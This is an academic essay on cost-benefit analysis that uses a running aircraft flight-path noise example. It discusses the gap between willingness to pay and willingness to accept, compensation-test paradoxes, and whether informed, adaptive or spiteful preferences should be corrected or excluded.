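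The best-known evidence comes from a 1990 coffee mug experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. The median owner wanted $7.12 to give up a mug, while the median buyer would pay $2.87, according to the survey of the field in Charles-Cadogan (2026), *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*. Owning a mug makes nobody much richer, so an income effect can hardly explain the difference.

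Governments most need to value public and non-market goods, and *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found that the gap is larger for these than for ordinary private goods. The average ratio in its data was 3.28, and the average for environmental goods was 6.23, compared with only 1.75 and about 1.67 for East and West. Better methods and experience of valuing the good reduced the gap, but weak methods did not fully account for it.

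The gap between WTA and WTP seems to be smaller in health care. Wang, Yan and Li (2025), in *A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities*, collected 35 studies and subgroups and found a median ratio of WTA to WTP of 1.61, with WTA higher in 29 of them. The ratios ran from 0.14 to 29.19, but the highest is not very reliable because it comes from a survey of 104 patients in Nigeria in which about 5% answered the WTA question and 97% the WTP question. The median was 1.3 in studies of patients and 3.55 in studies of the general public.

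The average gap between people's selling and buying prices hides a lot of variation. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) let 4,000 American adults buy and sell lottery tickets with real payoffs, typically a 50% chance of about $10. On average, people wanted 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it. The mean ratio of selling price to buying price was 2.07, but the median was only 1.18, and 30% of people would pay more for a ticket than they would accept to sell it.

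The same surveys found almost no correlation between a person's WTA and her WTP. This is arguably a bigger problem for cost-benefit analysis than the average gap, because switching from one measure to the other can change who appears to care most. If WTA were always three times WTP, an analyst could convert one into the other.

Economists disagree about what causes the gap. *The endowment effect* (Blaschke, Bühren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 680 publications and found that the dominant explanations were psychological ownership and loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. But Chapman and colleagues found little sign that people who are more loss-averse about gambles have larger gaps. They think the data better fit theories such as one in which people who are unsure what a good is worth to them cautiously ask for the top of their range when selling and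 offer the bottom when buying. The cause matters because a gap that comes from confusion might be a reason to correct the figures, but a gap that exists because quiet has no good substitute would not.

### Boadway's paradox

Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a positive sum of compensating variations is not a sign that the gainers could compensate the losers, although analysts usually treat it as one.

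The same two people have two units of each good between them. In state E, person 1 holds 1x and 2y and person 2 holds 1x, so their utilities are 5 and 2. Neither wants to trade if x costs £1 and y costs £2. In state F, person 1 holds 1y and person 2 holds 2x and 1y, so their utilities are 2 and 5. Neither wants to trade if x costs £2 and y costs £1.

Consider the move from E to F, using F's prices. Person 2's holdings are worth £5, and he could get back to his old utility of 2 by spending £2, so he would pay up to £3 for the move. Person 1's holdings are worth £1. She could get back to her old utility of 5 by buying 2.5 units of y for £2.50, so she needs £1.50. The sum is

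£3 − £1.50 = +£1.50.

Yet person 2 cannot compensate her, because the calculation assumes she can buy 2.5 units of y and only two exist. State E was efficient and F contains the same goods, so any redistribution that gets her back to 5 leaves him with no more than the 2 he started with. The two states are mirror images, so the sum for moving back from F to E is also +£1.50.

Since the total goods are the same in both states, everyone's old holdings together cost as much at the new prices as everyone's new holdings. Nobody needs more than the cost of her old holdings to reach her old utility, and she needs less if she can switch to something that has become cheaper. The sum of willingness to pay therefore can't be negative, and it is positive if anyone would switch. Feldman reports that the same holds for moves between efficient allocations when the economy also produces goods, which makes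 the inconsistency "the rule, not the exception".

*The Boadway Paradox Revisited* (Johansson and Kriström, 2022) proposes calculating compensating variations at the prices that would prevail if the gainers really paid the losers. This measure correctly reflects the gainers' inability to compensate, but it requires a model of how prices would respond to payments that nobody intends to make. Because it tracks the compensation test, it will also reproduce Scitovsky's reversals.

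### When the sum is consistent

In *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) worked out how much one would have to assume to avoid these contradictions. They found that a positive sum is necessary for the gainers to be able to compensate the losers, at least where a government can make lump-sum transfers, but it is not sufficient. A negative sum is therefore still useful, because it rules out compensation.

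Reversals and cycles can be ruled out altogether only if all households have almost identical quasi-homothetic preferences. Preferences are quasi-homothetic if, at given prices, a household divides each extra pound among goods in the same proportions however much it already has. If those proportions are also the same for everyone, moving a pound from one household to another leaves total demand unchanged. Paying compensation then doesn't change prices, and the economy behaves as if it had a single consumer, so adding up willingness to pay doesn't produce reversals or cycles.

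The condition would require households with incomes of £15,000 and £60,000 to split an extra £100 between food, rent and holidays in the same way. Blackorby and Donaldson say that real economies do not satisfy it, and it is hard to imagine one that would.

According to Feldman, the sum is consistent if there is only one good, if relative prices stay the same, or if people do not switch between goods as prices change. Cost-benefit studies normally assume that relative prices stay the same, which is reasonable for a new footbridge but less so for a national carbon tax. Even where the assumption is reasonable, it makes the sum consistent only for goods that people can buy freely at a price. East and West cannot buy quiet this way, and their figures conflict even though no price has changed.

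### Scitovsky's double test

Scitovsky proposed the two-part test that EPA states, in which a change must pass and its reversal must fail. This prevents two options from each ranking above the other, but it leaves many pairs unranked. C and D each pass the single test against the other, and the routes over East and West each fail it, so the double test ranks neither pair, and in practice the aircraft would stay on their existing route.

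Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that the test depends too much on how the goods are distributed. Let G be a state with the same total goods as D, but in which person 1 has half the x and all the y, and person 2 has the other half of the x. Their utilities are 4.5 and 1, compared with 3 and 2 in C. The move from C to G passes the double test, because D's goods could make both people better off than in C, and C's goods could never give person 1 more than 4. So the test cannot rank C against D, but a move from C to the same total goods as D passes if person 2 loses half of what he had.

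Samuelson would prefer a new state to an old one only if, for every way of sharing the old state's goods, some way of sharing the new state's goods is better for everyone. This test doesn't depend on how goods are actually distributed, but it leaves even more pairs of states unranked. When a policy provides more of one good and less of another, often neither state passes the test against the other.

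The double test can also rank three options in a circle, so that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Suppose an airport is considering three plans that would affect two residents, Ann and Bob. For any two plans, each resident's WTP equals their WTA, so the circle can't come from a gap between WTP and WTA.

| Move | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
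| Plan 1 to plan 2 | +£300 | −£100 | +£200 |
| Plan 2 to plan 3 | +£300 | −£100 | +£200 |
| Plan 3 to plan 1 | −£400 | +£500 | +£100 |

Every move passes and every reversal fails, yet three approved moves bring the airport back to plan 1. Both residents have consistent rankings. Ann prefers plan 3 to plan 2 and plan 2 to plan 1, and Bob ranks them in the opposite order. But Ann values the two steps together at less than the sum of their separate values to her, and Bob minds the combined change more than she values it. Majority voting can also produce cycles, but only with at least three voters.

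Fixed distributional weights would not remove the circle. If Bob's pounds counted double, the three sums would all still be positive, at +£100, +£100 and +£600.

### A fixed reference point

The circle arises because each comparison measures money from a different starting point. An analyst could instead use one plan as the reference and work out what gain or loss of money under that plan would be as good or bad for each resident as switching to each other plan. Adding these amounts across residents gives each plan a single total, and ranking the plans by total cannot produce a circle.

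| Reference | Total for plan 1 | Total for plan 2 | Total for plan 3 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0 | +£200 | −£100 | Plan 2 |
| Plan 2 | −£200 | 0 | +£200 | Plan 3 |
| Plan 3 | +£100 | −£200 | 0 | Plan 1 |

Each row is a valid ranking, but each puts a different plan first. Ann's and Bob's preferences give no reason to favour one row over another, so whoever chooses the reference decides which plan wins.

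If analysts measure from the status quo, which seems the natural reference, their reference changes whenever the government adopts a new plan. Analysts who start from plan 1 will recommend plan 2, and their successors, who start from plan 2, will recommend plan 3. To avoid the circle, a government would have to keep measuring from plan 1 long after abandoning it. The sums would then no longer show whether today's gainers could compensate today's losers, which was the method's original rationale.

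For East and West, one natural reference is that both start with quiet. Flying over East then costs £700 and flying over West costs £500, so the aircraft should go over West. If both start with noise, relief is worth £400 to East and £300 to West, so the aircraft should again go over West. The two references agree here only because East's figures are higher on both measures. WTA and WTP were only weakly correlated in the lottery surveys, so we could not count on such agreement.

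### Keeping to small changes

The last repair is to use the sum only for small projects. In standard theory, small projects hardly affect prices, and WTP and WTA are almost equal. If such a project has a positive sum, reversing it has a negative one.

Shrinking the project may not close the gap, because much of the evidence for the gap comes from experiments with mugs and $10 lotteries, where the stakes are very small. In Charles-Cadogan's model, the gap narrows as a transaction becomes more familiar, larger or more like a market purchase. If that is right, shrinking the project could widen the gap.

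A series of small changes can also have a positive total even though it ends where it began. In the original flight-path case, suppose that the two households differ only in income. Moving the aircraft from the richer household to the poorer one has a sum of +£700. If the government then swaps their incomes, one household gains exactly what the other loses, so the sum is zero. The household under the aircraft is now the richer one, so moving the aircraft back adds another £700. A second swap of incomes returns both households to where they began, with £1,400 of recorded gains. Moving one flight and a few pounds at a time would make every step small, but it wouldn't remove the gains.

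Restricting the method to small changes would also exclude new airports, national carbon prices and most of the other decisions governments particularly want advice on. Feldman accepts that applied economists will use the sum for these anyway, hoping that relative prices do not change too much, and calls this "a leap of faith".

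## Preferences that miss a person's own good, and how to correct them

The flight-path sums have so far taken each household's own figure as correct. Distributional weights change how much the poorer household's £200 counts, but they do not test whether £200 is a good measure of what the noise would do to that household. An economist who thinks it is would probably argue like this:

1. What people choose, or say they would choose, shows what they prefer.
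2. A person's life goes better when she gets what she prefers.
3. Her WTP measures, in money, how much better it goes.

If all three premises are true, WTP measures welfare. The premise about money holds for one person at a time, but not across people with different incomes. The premises about choice and about getting what one prefers can also fail, and the right correction depends on which one fails.

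### The preference theory of welfare

According to the preference theory of welfare, getting what we prefer is what makes our lives go well. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explains that a preference counts as satisfied if the preferred state of affairs comes about, even if the person feels no satisfaction.

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argues against measuring welfare by happiness because people want more than pleasant states of mind. They want real success and real love from other people, and would not settle for a convincing illusion of them. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and their own pleasure in it is secondary. A mother living under the flight path wants her children to sleep well, and just believing that they do would not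 be enough for her.

But if preferences can be about things a person never experiences, she can get what she prefers without being affected at all. Someone who has emigrated to New Zealand may still prefer that her old street be quiet. If aircraft stop flying over it and she never finds out, her preference is satisfied, but it is hard to see how her life has improved. Fumagalli accepts that such cases are contested but replies that many others are not, because people often know whether they got what they wanted and often want things that concern their own lives.

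Critics such as the philosopher Richard Kraut object to the theory more generally. They deny that quiet is good for someone simply because she prefers it, however well informed she is. A more natural explanation is that she prefers it because she thinks it is good for her, and she could be wrong.

### Where preferences and welfare come apart

Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly believes that B is, and so he prefers B, which would do nothing for him. He might pay £50 for B and nothing for A, and an analyst who added up willingness to pay would then rank B above A.

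Which premise fails depends on how we describe Ron's preference. If he prefers B, his choice accurately shows his preference, but getting what he prefers is bad for him. If he really prefers whatever will cure him, getting that would be good for him, but his choice of B does not show that preference. In either case, £50 is not what B is worth to Ron.

Preferences can also miss a person's good without any factual error. People who have had very little for a long time may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Philosophers call preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women.

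Suppose the poorer district already lies beside a motorway, and two households there would each accept £200 to put up with the aircraft. One has grown used to noise and sleeps through it. The other sleeps badly but has stopped thinking of quiet as something people like them can have. The £200 may be about right for the first household but is too low for the second, and someone who sees only the figures can't tell which household is which. Distributional weights don't help, because they correct for how much £200 means to someone on £15,000 and would raise both figures equally.

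The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker defends cost-benefit analysis even when preferences adapt to circumstances, but he accepts that a bias towards the status quo remains. This bias could reinforce itself under a flight path. If people who have lived with noise ask for less compensation, an authority that decides by summing what people would pay or accept will tend to send them more noise.

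Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) describes a third kind of case, commitment, in which you choose something you expect to be worse for you because you think it is right. Sen distinguished this from sympathy, in which another person's suffering makes you feel worse. A householder in the richer district might be willing to pay £900 for quiet if she thought only of herself, but nothing to move the aircraft because she thinks it unfair to push the noise onto someone else. Her preference, in the sense of a total comparative judgment, is for the aircraft to stay. An analyst who treated her zero as a measure of her welfare would wrongly conclude that the noise does her no harm. Whether a government should ignore moral preferences because of what they are about is a separate question.

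### Preferences as evidence

Cost-benefit analysis could survive without the preference theory. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) concede that welfare is not preference satisfaction. They argue that economists need only the weaker claim that people's preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. On this account, Ron's preference for B is simply bad evidence of what is good for him.

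There is good reason to trust such evidence in ordinary cases. Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, points out that analysts defer to people's preferences but not to their beliefs. Analysts ask scientists how dangerous a chemical is, and ask the public how much it would pay to avoid the danger. He explains that scientists know most about the natural world, but individuals have the longest and most detailed experience of how things affect their own lives.

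If Railton's explanation is why we should trust people's figures, we should trust some figures more than others. The richer households have lived under the aircraft, so their £900 is based on years of experience. The poorer households have never had aircraft overhead, so their £200 is a guess and therefore weaker evidence. An analyst who took the explanation seriously would look for people who had moved from a quiet street to one under a flight path, and ask how their view of the noise had changed.

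Hausman's 2012 book lists flaws that should make an analyst doubt a figure, including overconfidence, inattention, addiction and status quo bias. The list is long, and the philosopher Sarch objects that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of their welfare, or at least the best evidence available. It is difficult to see how they could do so without saying more about welfare, since they would need some other way to assess it, just as testing a thermometer requires another way to tell the temperature. But Hausman and McPherson want their defence to be independent of any theory of welfare.

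They could reply that theories of welfare agree about a lot. Almost all of them count chronic lack of sleep as bad for a person, so an analyst could check whether people who sleep worse under the flight path would also pay more to be rid of the aircraft noise. This would test the evidence where the theories agree, but it would not help to value a quiet garden for someone who sleeps well.

### What people would prefer if they knew more

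Harsanyi kept the preference theory but changed which preferences it uses. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he distinguished people's manifest preferences, which they show in what they do and say, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were "in a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". In his later essay on utilities, he called these two kinds actual and informed preferences.

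Ron's informed preference is for medicine A. Relying on this preference respects Ron more than it may seem to. A is better for him because he wants to recover and would choose A if he knew the facts, not because his doctor wants him to have it.

Informed preferences can also differ from what a doctor would recommend. Harsanyi considers a drug addict who knows that the habit may ruin his health, work and family life, but enjoys the drug and dreads withdrawal. If he concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without it, and shows that he means it by seeking medical help, his informed preference is to stop, even though he usually gives in. If he concludes after equally careful thought that he would be better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that as his informed preference. Harsanyi expects most patients in severe pain to want their painkillers, but mentions that Freud refused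 strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly.

People can be well informed and still have preferences that seem not to be their own. Someone who washes his hands dozens of times a day, for example, may know that they are clean. Harsanyi therefore requires preferences to be genuine as well as informed, which rules out compulsive preferences and those that people have talked themselves into because having them seems sophisticated.

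Richard Brandt proposed a test for such cases in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A desire is rational, in his sense, if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A fear of aircraft left over from one frightening childhood flight might fade after enough of this, in which case paying to avoid that fear would not count as rational. But repetition can change desires without correcting anything. Someone who watched footage of plane crashes every morning might lose all desire to fly, even though she already knew how rare crashes are.

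Brandt also raised the problem that desires change. A household might pay £900 today to escape the noise but only £300 after five years of getting used to it. Harsanyi replies that the theory can use only the person's present informed preferences. That gives a definite answer, probably below £900, because an informed household would already know that the noise will bother it less in time.

Harsanyi moved only from actual to informed preferences, but *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that the same reasoning, followed to the end, leads to happiness. However, people's reports of their own happiness are also unstable, because people tend to give most weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. For example, a life satisfaction survey that began with questions about aircraft might make a district seem unhappier than it is.

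### The flight path with the false belief removed

Suppose that £300 of each richer household's £900 rests on a mistaken belief that the noise level in these streets will damage the children's hearing. An analyst who uses idealised preferences removes the £300, as with the false belief about roof tiles. The sum for each pair of households is then £600 − £200 = +£400, so the aircraft should still move. That conclusion would change only if error accounted for more than £700 of the richer household's £900.

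If the poorer households share the belief, the analyst must correct their figure too. Suppose £80 of their £200 comes from the same fear, so that they would accept £120 if they knew the facts. The sum is then £600 − £120 = +£480. If the analyst corrected only the poorer households' figure, the sum would be £900 − £120 = +£780. An authority that wanted to move the aircraft would have a reason to reassure only the poorer district.

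Errors can also make people ask for too little. If the poorer households did not know about a real risk to their health, and would want £650 once they learned of it, the sum would be £600 − £650 = −£50 and the aircraft should stay.

Part of the £300 may still need to be counted. A mother who lies awake worrying about her children's hearing loses sleep even if the worry is unjustified. Harsanyi weights such distress according to the person's informed preferences, and presumes that it would get less weight than distress based on fact. If the authority cannot persuade the household that its children are safe, and an informed person would pay £100 to spare herself the worry, the right figure is £700 and the sum is +£500.

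The correction also affects compensation. A richer household that thinks quiet is worth £900 would pay its poorer counterpart £700 to have the aircraft moved, and the poorer household would accept. But if quiet is actually worth £600 to the richer household, the deal leaves it £100 worse off. So we can no longer use the corrected sum to predict which bargains people would accept, although it is a better guide to which ones would benefit them.

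### Adler and Posner's corrections

In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1999), the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner reject the potential compensation test as a justification for cost-benefit analysis and defend the method as a rough guide to overall well-being. They consider it a reasonable way for government agencies to maximise welfare where preferences are undistorted or analysts can reconstruct undistorted ones.

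In *Implementing Cost-Benefit Analysis When Preferences Are Distorted*, Adler and Posner (2000) call a preference distorted if satisfying it does not make the person better off. They list disinterested, uninformed, adaptive and objectively bad preferences as the usual examples. They found that agencies already recognised these problems but handled them ad hoc. They describe conditions under which agencies should construct informed or non-adaptive preferences, discount objectively bad ones and treat people differently according to their wealth.

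An analyst can correct an uninformed preference by supplying the missing fact, but it is harder to know how to correct an adaptive one. The household beside the motorway may fully understand how noise affects sleep and still want only £200. The analyst could ask households on the same income who have always lived somewhere quiet. If they would need £450 to accept the aircraft, using their figure for the motorway household reduces the corrected sum from +£400 to £600 − £450 = +£150. But this assumes that the household has only resigned itself to the noise. If it has really grown used to it, £200 was accurate and the analyst should not have replaced it.

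An agency that discounts "objectively bad" preferences goes further still. To call a fully informed person's preference bad for her, it needs a view of what is good for people that does not come from their preferences, and it must defend that view to people who disagree.

Adler later treated the matter partly as one of deference. In an interview with Abrahamson and Jitendranath (2023) in *What Public Policy Can Be*, he said that we should defer, up to a point, to an autonomous person about what is good for her, and that he would defer to her well-informed and rational preferences. One of his books gives an example of a poorly informed preference. Felix wants to be a litigator because he has watched courtroom dramas, and does not know that he would spend most of his time reading documents and writing briefs. But Adler also saw a danger in correcting too much, because if analysts alter someone's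 preferences enough, the result has nothing to do with her and the reason for deferring to her disappears.

### Could a fully informed self advise you?

Several philosophers think that full information alone would change a resident too much. If she knew every fact about noise, sleep and property, and also knew first-hand what it was like to be a monk, a concert pianist and a baggage handler, she might find a suburban garden dull whether or not aircraft flew over it. Tyler Cowen, quoted by Fumagalli, objects that a self with radically different mental capacities is "a different individual altogether" and so cannot judge the original person's welfare.

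Peter Railton had suggested a way round this in 1986. We can ask what the informed person would want for her actual, less informed self, rather than what she would want for herself. The all-knowing resident may have no use for the garden, but she knows how much the ordinary one enjoys it. The philosopher David Sobel, though a leading critic of full-information accounts, called this "a step in the right direction". Don Loeb doubts that what such a different person wants, even on my behalf, could determine what is good for me. Connie Rosati argues that I may not recognise the informed person's judgments as authoritative for me. A very knowledgeable adviser might, after all, be bored by my life or contemptuous of it.

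Another difficulty is how she would acquire the information. Some things, such as what it is like to live in silence, may be impossible to grasp fully without experiencing them. Nobody can live several lives at once, so she would have to live them in some order, and the order might affect what she came to prefer. For example, she may find a monastery blissful after ten years beside a runway, but if she lived in the monastery first, she might later find the runway unbearable or welcome its noise. If she forgot each life before starting the next, the order would not matter, but then she could not compare them.

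So one person may have several fully informed preferences. Suppose a richer household would end up willing to pay £600 for quiet by one route to full information and £350 by another. The flight-path sum would be +£400 or +£150, and there would be no fact about which was correct. The authority could still go ahead, since both sums are positive. But if one of the routes led the household to be willing to pay only £150, the sum for that route would be −£50, and the authority could not use the sums to decide.

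Fumagalli responds by giving up ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited mental ability, and defending informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgment about the options they face. To value a change in the flight path, a household needs to know how loud the aircraft will be, how often they will come, and how the noise affects sleep and health, but not what it is like to live a very different life, such as a monk's.

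This seems right for most policies, and it makes Cowen's objection much weaker, because a householder who has read a leaflet about noise is still the same person. But it leaves open how much information is enough. Fumagalli accepts that the answer can vary with the people and the choice, which gives whoever writes the leaflet some discretion. Well-informed households may also still disagree about where the aircraft should go.

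### A mug with two values

Ron's mistake is easy to identify because medicine A works and B doesn't. Behavioural economists have found many inconsistencies in people's choices that no fact of this kind would resolve. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) uses the 1990 coffee mug experiment as an example, focusing on a group of students who were neither buying nor selling.

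Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler randomly assigned students to groups. They gave each student in one group a mug and asked whether she would sell it at each of a range of prices. They gave students in another group nothing and asked them to choose between a mug and the money at each of the same prices. Sellers and choosers faced identical outcomes, since each would go home with either a mug or cash. Sellers valued the mug at a median of $7.12, and choosers at a median of $3.12.

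The likely explanation is loss aversion, since sellers were thinking about losing a mug and choosers about gaining one. Being told that a mug is already yours hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. So at least one of the valuations appears to be mistaken, but the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers' $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 is too low.

Moods raise a similar problem. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack to be delivered a week later. People were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Harsanyi would ask what they would choose in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. It is not clear whether people are in that state after eating, when they may have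 forgotten how good a Mars bar can be, or when they are hungry and can think of little else.

### Recovering preferences from inconsistent choices

Behavioural welfare economics is the attempt to measure welfare despite such inconsistencies. In the best-known approach, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler treat a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The analyst must then work out what the person would have chosen under those conditions, which Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call preference purification.

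Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 to correct such preferences with a formula. Infante and colleagues test the idea on a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, in which people make two choices. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

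In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability. Let u be the utility of $500,000 and v the utility of $2,500,000, with nothing scoring zero. Taking the certain $500,000 means that

u > 0.10v + 0.89u, and so 0.11u > 0.10v.

Choosing the 10% chance of $2,500,000 over the 11% chance of $500,000 means that 0.10v > 0.11u, which contradicts it.

Bleichrodt and his colleagues had in mind a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a model in which people exaggerate some differences in probability, such as the difference between 99% and certainty, and give losses more weight than gains. She then removes those two effects and chooses based on the preferences that remain.

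Infante and colleagues doubt that this corrects any error. The people who answer Allais's questions know that the chance of getting nothing is 1%, because the question tells them so. There is no reason to think that they misjudged the probabilities and calculated expected utilities from them, although their choices are consistent with that.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method relies much less on guesses about psychology. They separate the options a person chooses between from ancillary conditions, which may affect her choice but which the analyst considers irrelevant to her welfare, such as whether she is selling or choosing. On their method, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If her choice changes with the conditions, the method does not rank the options. Analysts can rank more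 options by discarding choices she made when she could not take in the information or carry out her intentions.

Suppose one person would behave like both the median seller and the median chooser. She would always take $8 over the mug and the mug over $2, so the method settles those comparisons. For amounts between $3.12 and $7.12, it does not rank the mug against the money.

Something similar is possible for aircraft noise, with a household's WTP as the bottom of the range and its WTA as the top. In the original flight-path case, the £900 is a WTP and the £200 is a WTA. The sum of +£700 therefore uses the lowest value of the gain and the highest value of the loss, and any other values in the two ranges would give a larger sum in favour of the move. Correcting for the false belief about hearing reduces this minimum to +£400, which is still positive.

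The method is less decisive for East and West, the two households on equal incomes. East values quiet at between £400 and £700, and West at between £300 and £500. Moving the aircraft from East to West could therefore be worth anything from £400 − £500 = −£100 to £700 − £300 = +£400. Under a standard analysis, the move fails and the aircraft stay where they are. Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, the analyst would have to report that people's choices do not settle the question. That seems more honest, but a government still has to decide where the aircraft fly. Bernheim concedes that the method may not distinguish between many options where inconsistency is widespread, and the gap between WTA and WTP is particularly large for environmental goods.

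### Is there a consistent preference underneath?

Infante and colleagues think that Sunstein and Thaler's approach rests on a mistaken picture of each person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a shell of faulty psychology that stops the agent from getting what it wants. Purification is an attempt to see through the shell to those preferences, but Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no consistent preferences to find.

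Infante and colleagues' main argument uses a cafeteria example from Sunstein and Thaler. A customer called Joe picks whichever of the cream cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. The director wants to display the food to best serve Joe's real preference, so she tries to work out what he would choose if he had Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all available information, but were otherwise the same. Infante and colleagues call this version of Joe SuperReasoner.

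SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts don't determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment, and his reasons may not either. Since he has Joe's feelings, he is drawn to whichever food is at the front. If his reasons don't favour either food, he makes no error by taking the nearer one, so his choice can depend on the display just as Joe's does.

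If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. It would be strange to say that this ranking had been Joe's real preference all along. Hausman, who defends purification, accepts that sound reasoning need not produce a complete ranking.

Some economists might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that Kahneman called System 2, and the shell with fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking probably evolved later, to support automatic thinking when it runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason why reflective thinking should have a full set of preferences of its own.

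Defenders of purification reply that they don't need an inner agent. According to Fumagalli, the requirement that preferences be informed and consistent applies to the preferences themselves, however people came to have them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* makes a related argument from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. An analyst can see that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has inconsistent preferences without supposing that there is a better reasoner inside her.

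That answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't show which preference to change. On that question, Fumagalli cites experiments in which people who noticed their choices were intransitive were willing to revise them. If people correct themselves, the analyst is not imposing a standard they reject.

The statistician Leonard Savage revised his own choices in the Allais puzzle. He at first made the usual inconsistent choices, although his own theory ruled them out. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, and saw that in both cases the choice came down to whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He decided that he would not, changed his second answer and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what he did, but point out that another line of reflection might have led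 him to change his first answer instead. His revision shows that people can reach consistent preferences they are happy to live with, but not that they had those preferences before.

The objection also has less force against Bernheim and Rangel, who do not assume that a complete ranking exists. Bernheim thinks people often combine the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose. He is content to say nothing where choices conflict and no demonstrable mistake explains why.

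Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. When energy companies sell the same gas and electricity at different prices, and a customer confused by the tariffs picks the more expensive one, they think it reasonable to call that an error because we can safely assume she would rather pay less. The false belief about hearing is a similar case. The parents want to protect their children's hearing, but the noise does not threaten it, so the analyst can see that the £300 would buy no protection without needing a theory of an inner self. The mug and the cream cake are different because there is no agreed aim that the person has failed to achieve.

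They would also allow a doctor to use tidied-up preferences, provided that she didn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. They compare this with a model of unemployment that assumes each person has one home. An economist using the model must assign a single address to someone who has two, but she wouldn't say that he was mistaken about where he really lived. Likewise, an authority that has to make a decision might choose one value for quiet between a household's WTP and its WTA, and say openly that it chose the figure.

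Sugden's preferred alternative is to value people's opportunities to choose, without asking whether consistent preferences lie behind their choices. He thinks citizens may want governments to respect their choices even when they know those choices depend on context. His approach is attractive for cafeterias, where Joe can have whatever he likes, but less useful for a flight path, because no household can choose its own.

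### When to overrule a household's figure

If only some corrections are sound, it matters how sure an analyst must be before making one. *Behavioral Economics and Policy Evaluation* warns that officials who correct preferences may substitute their own judgment for information that only individuals have, and suggests requiring very strong evidence of substantial failures of choice. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein argues that regulators should presume that people's choices about their own lives deserve respect, if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. Evidence that the choices made people's lives worse could still override this presumption.

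These positions differ most over the motorway household. Its members are informed and its £200 is not obviously the result of bias, so the figure would probably stand under the stricter rule. Sunstein's rule would let a regulator raise it if there were good evidence, such as sleep records, that the household was suffering more than its answer suggested. Sunstein's rule seems better for adaptive preferences, because people who have resigned themselves to something are unlikely to provide that evidence by complaining.

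False beliefs can often be corrected more simply. Robinson and Hammitt (2011), in *Behavioral Economics and the Conduct of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, recommend concentrating on preferences that are reasonably well informed and thoughtful, and a survey can help produce them by giving people the facts before asking what they would pay. A richer household that learned the truth about aircraft noise and hearing could then revise its own £900 figure, and no official would have to guess how much of it came from fear. Some households would not believe what they were told, and an analyst would still have to decide how to treat their answers. Figures from house prices would be harder to correct, because the buyers have already paid and the price does not show how much they paid to protect their children's hearing.

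## Excluding malicious, external and altruistic preferences

Once the analyst has corrected the false belief about hearing, each richer household's figure for quiet is £600. Suppose £250 of that comes from spite, because the household enjoys the thought of people in the poorer district lying awake. More information would not remove this part. The household knows how loud the aircraft are and is glad of it. An analyst who thinks the £250 should not count has to leave it out because of what it is about, which is exclusion. The sum for each pair of households becomes

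£350 − £200 = +£150,

so the aircraft should still move. Spite would have to make up more than £400 of the £600 to change the recommendation.

Philosophers and economists have proposed excluding four classes of preference.

| Class | What the person wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial | Others to be worse off, out of sadism, envy or spite | Paying to keep another district awake |
| External | Others to get more or less of something | Wanting quiet to go to the town's oldest families |
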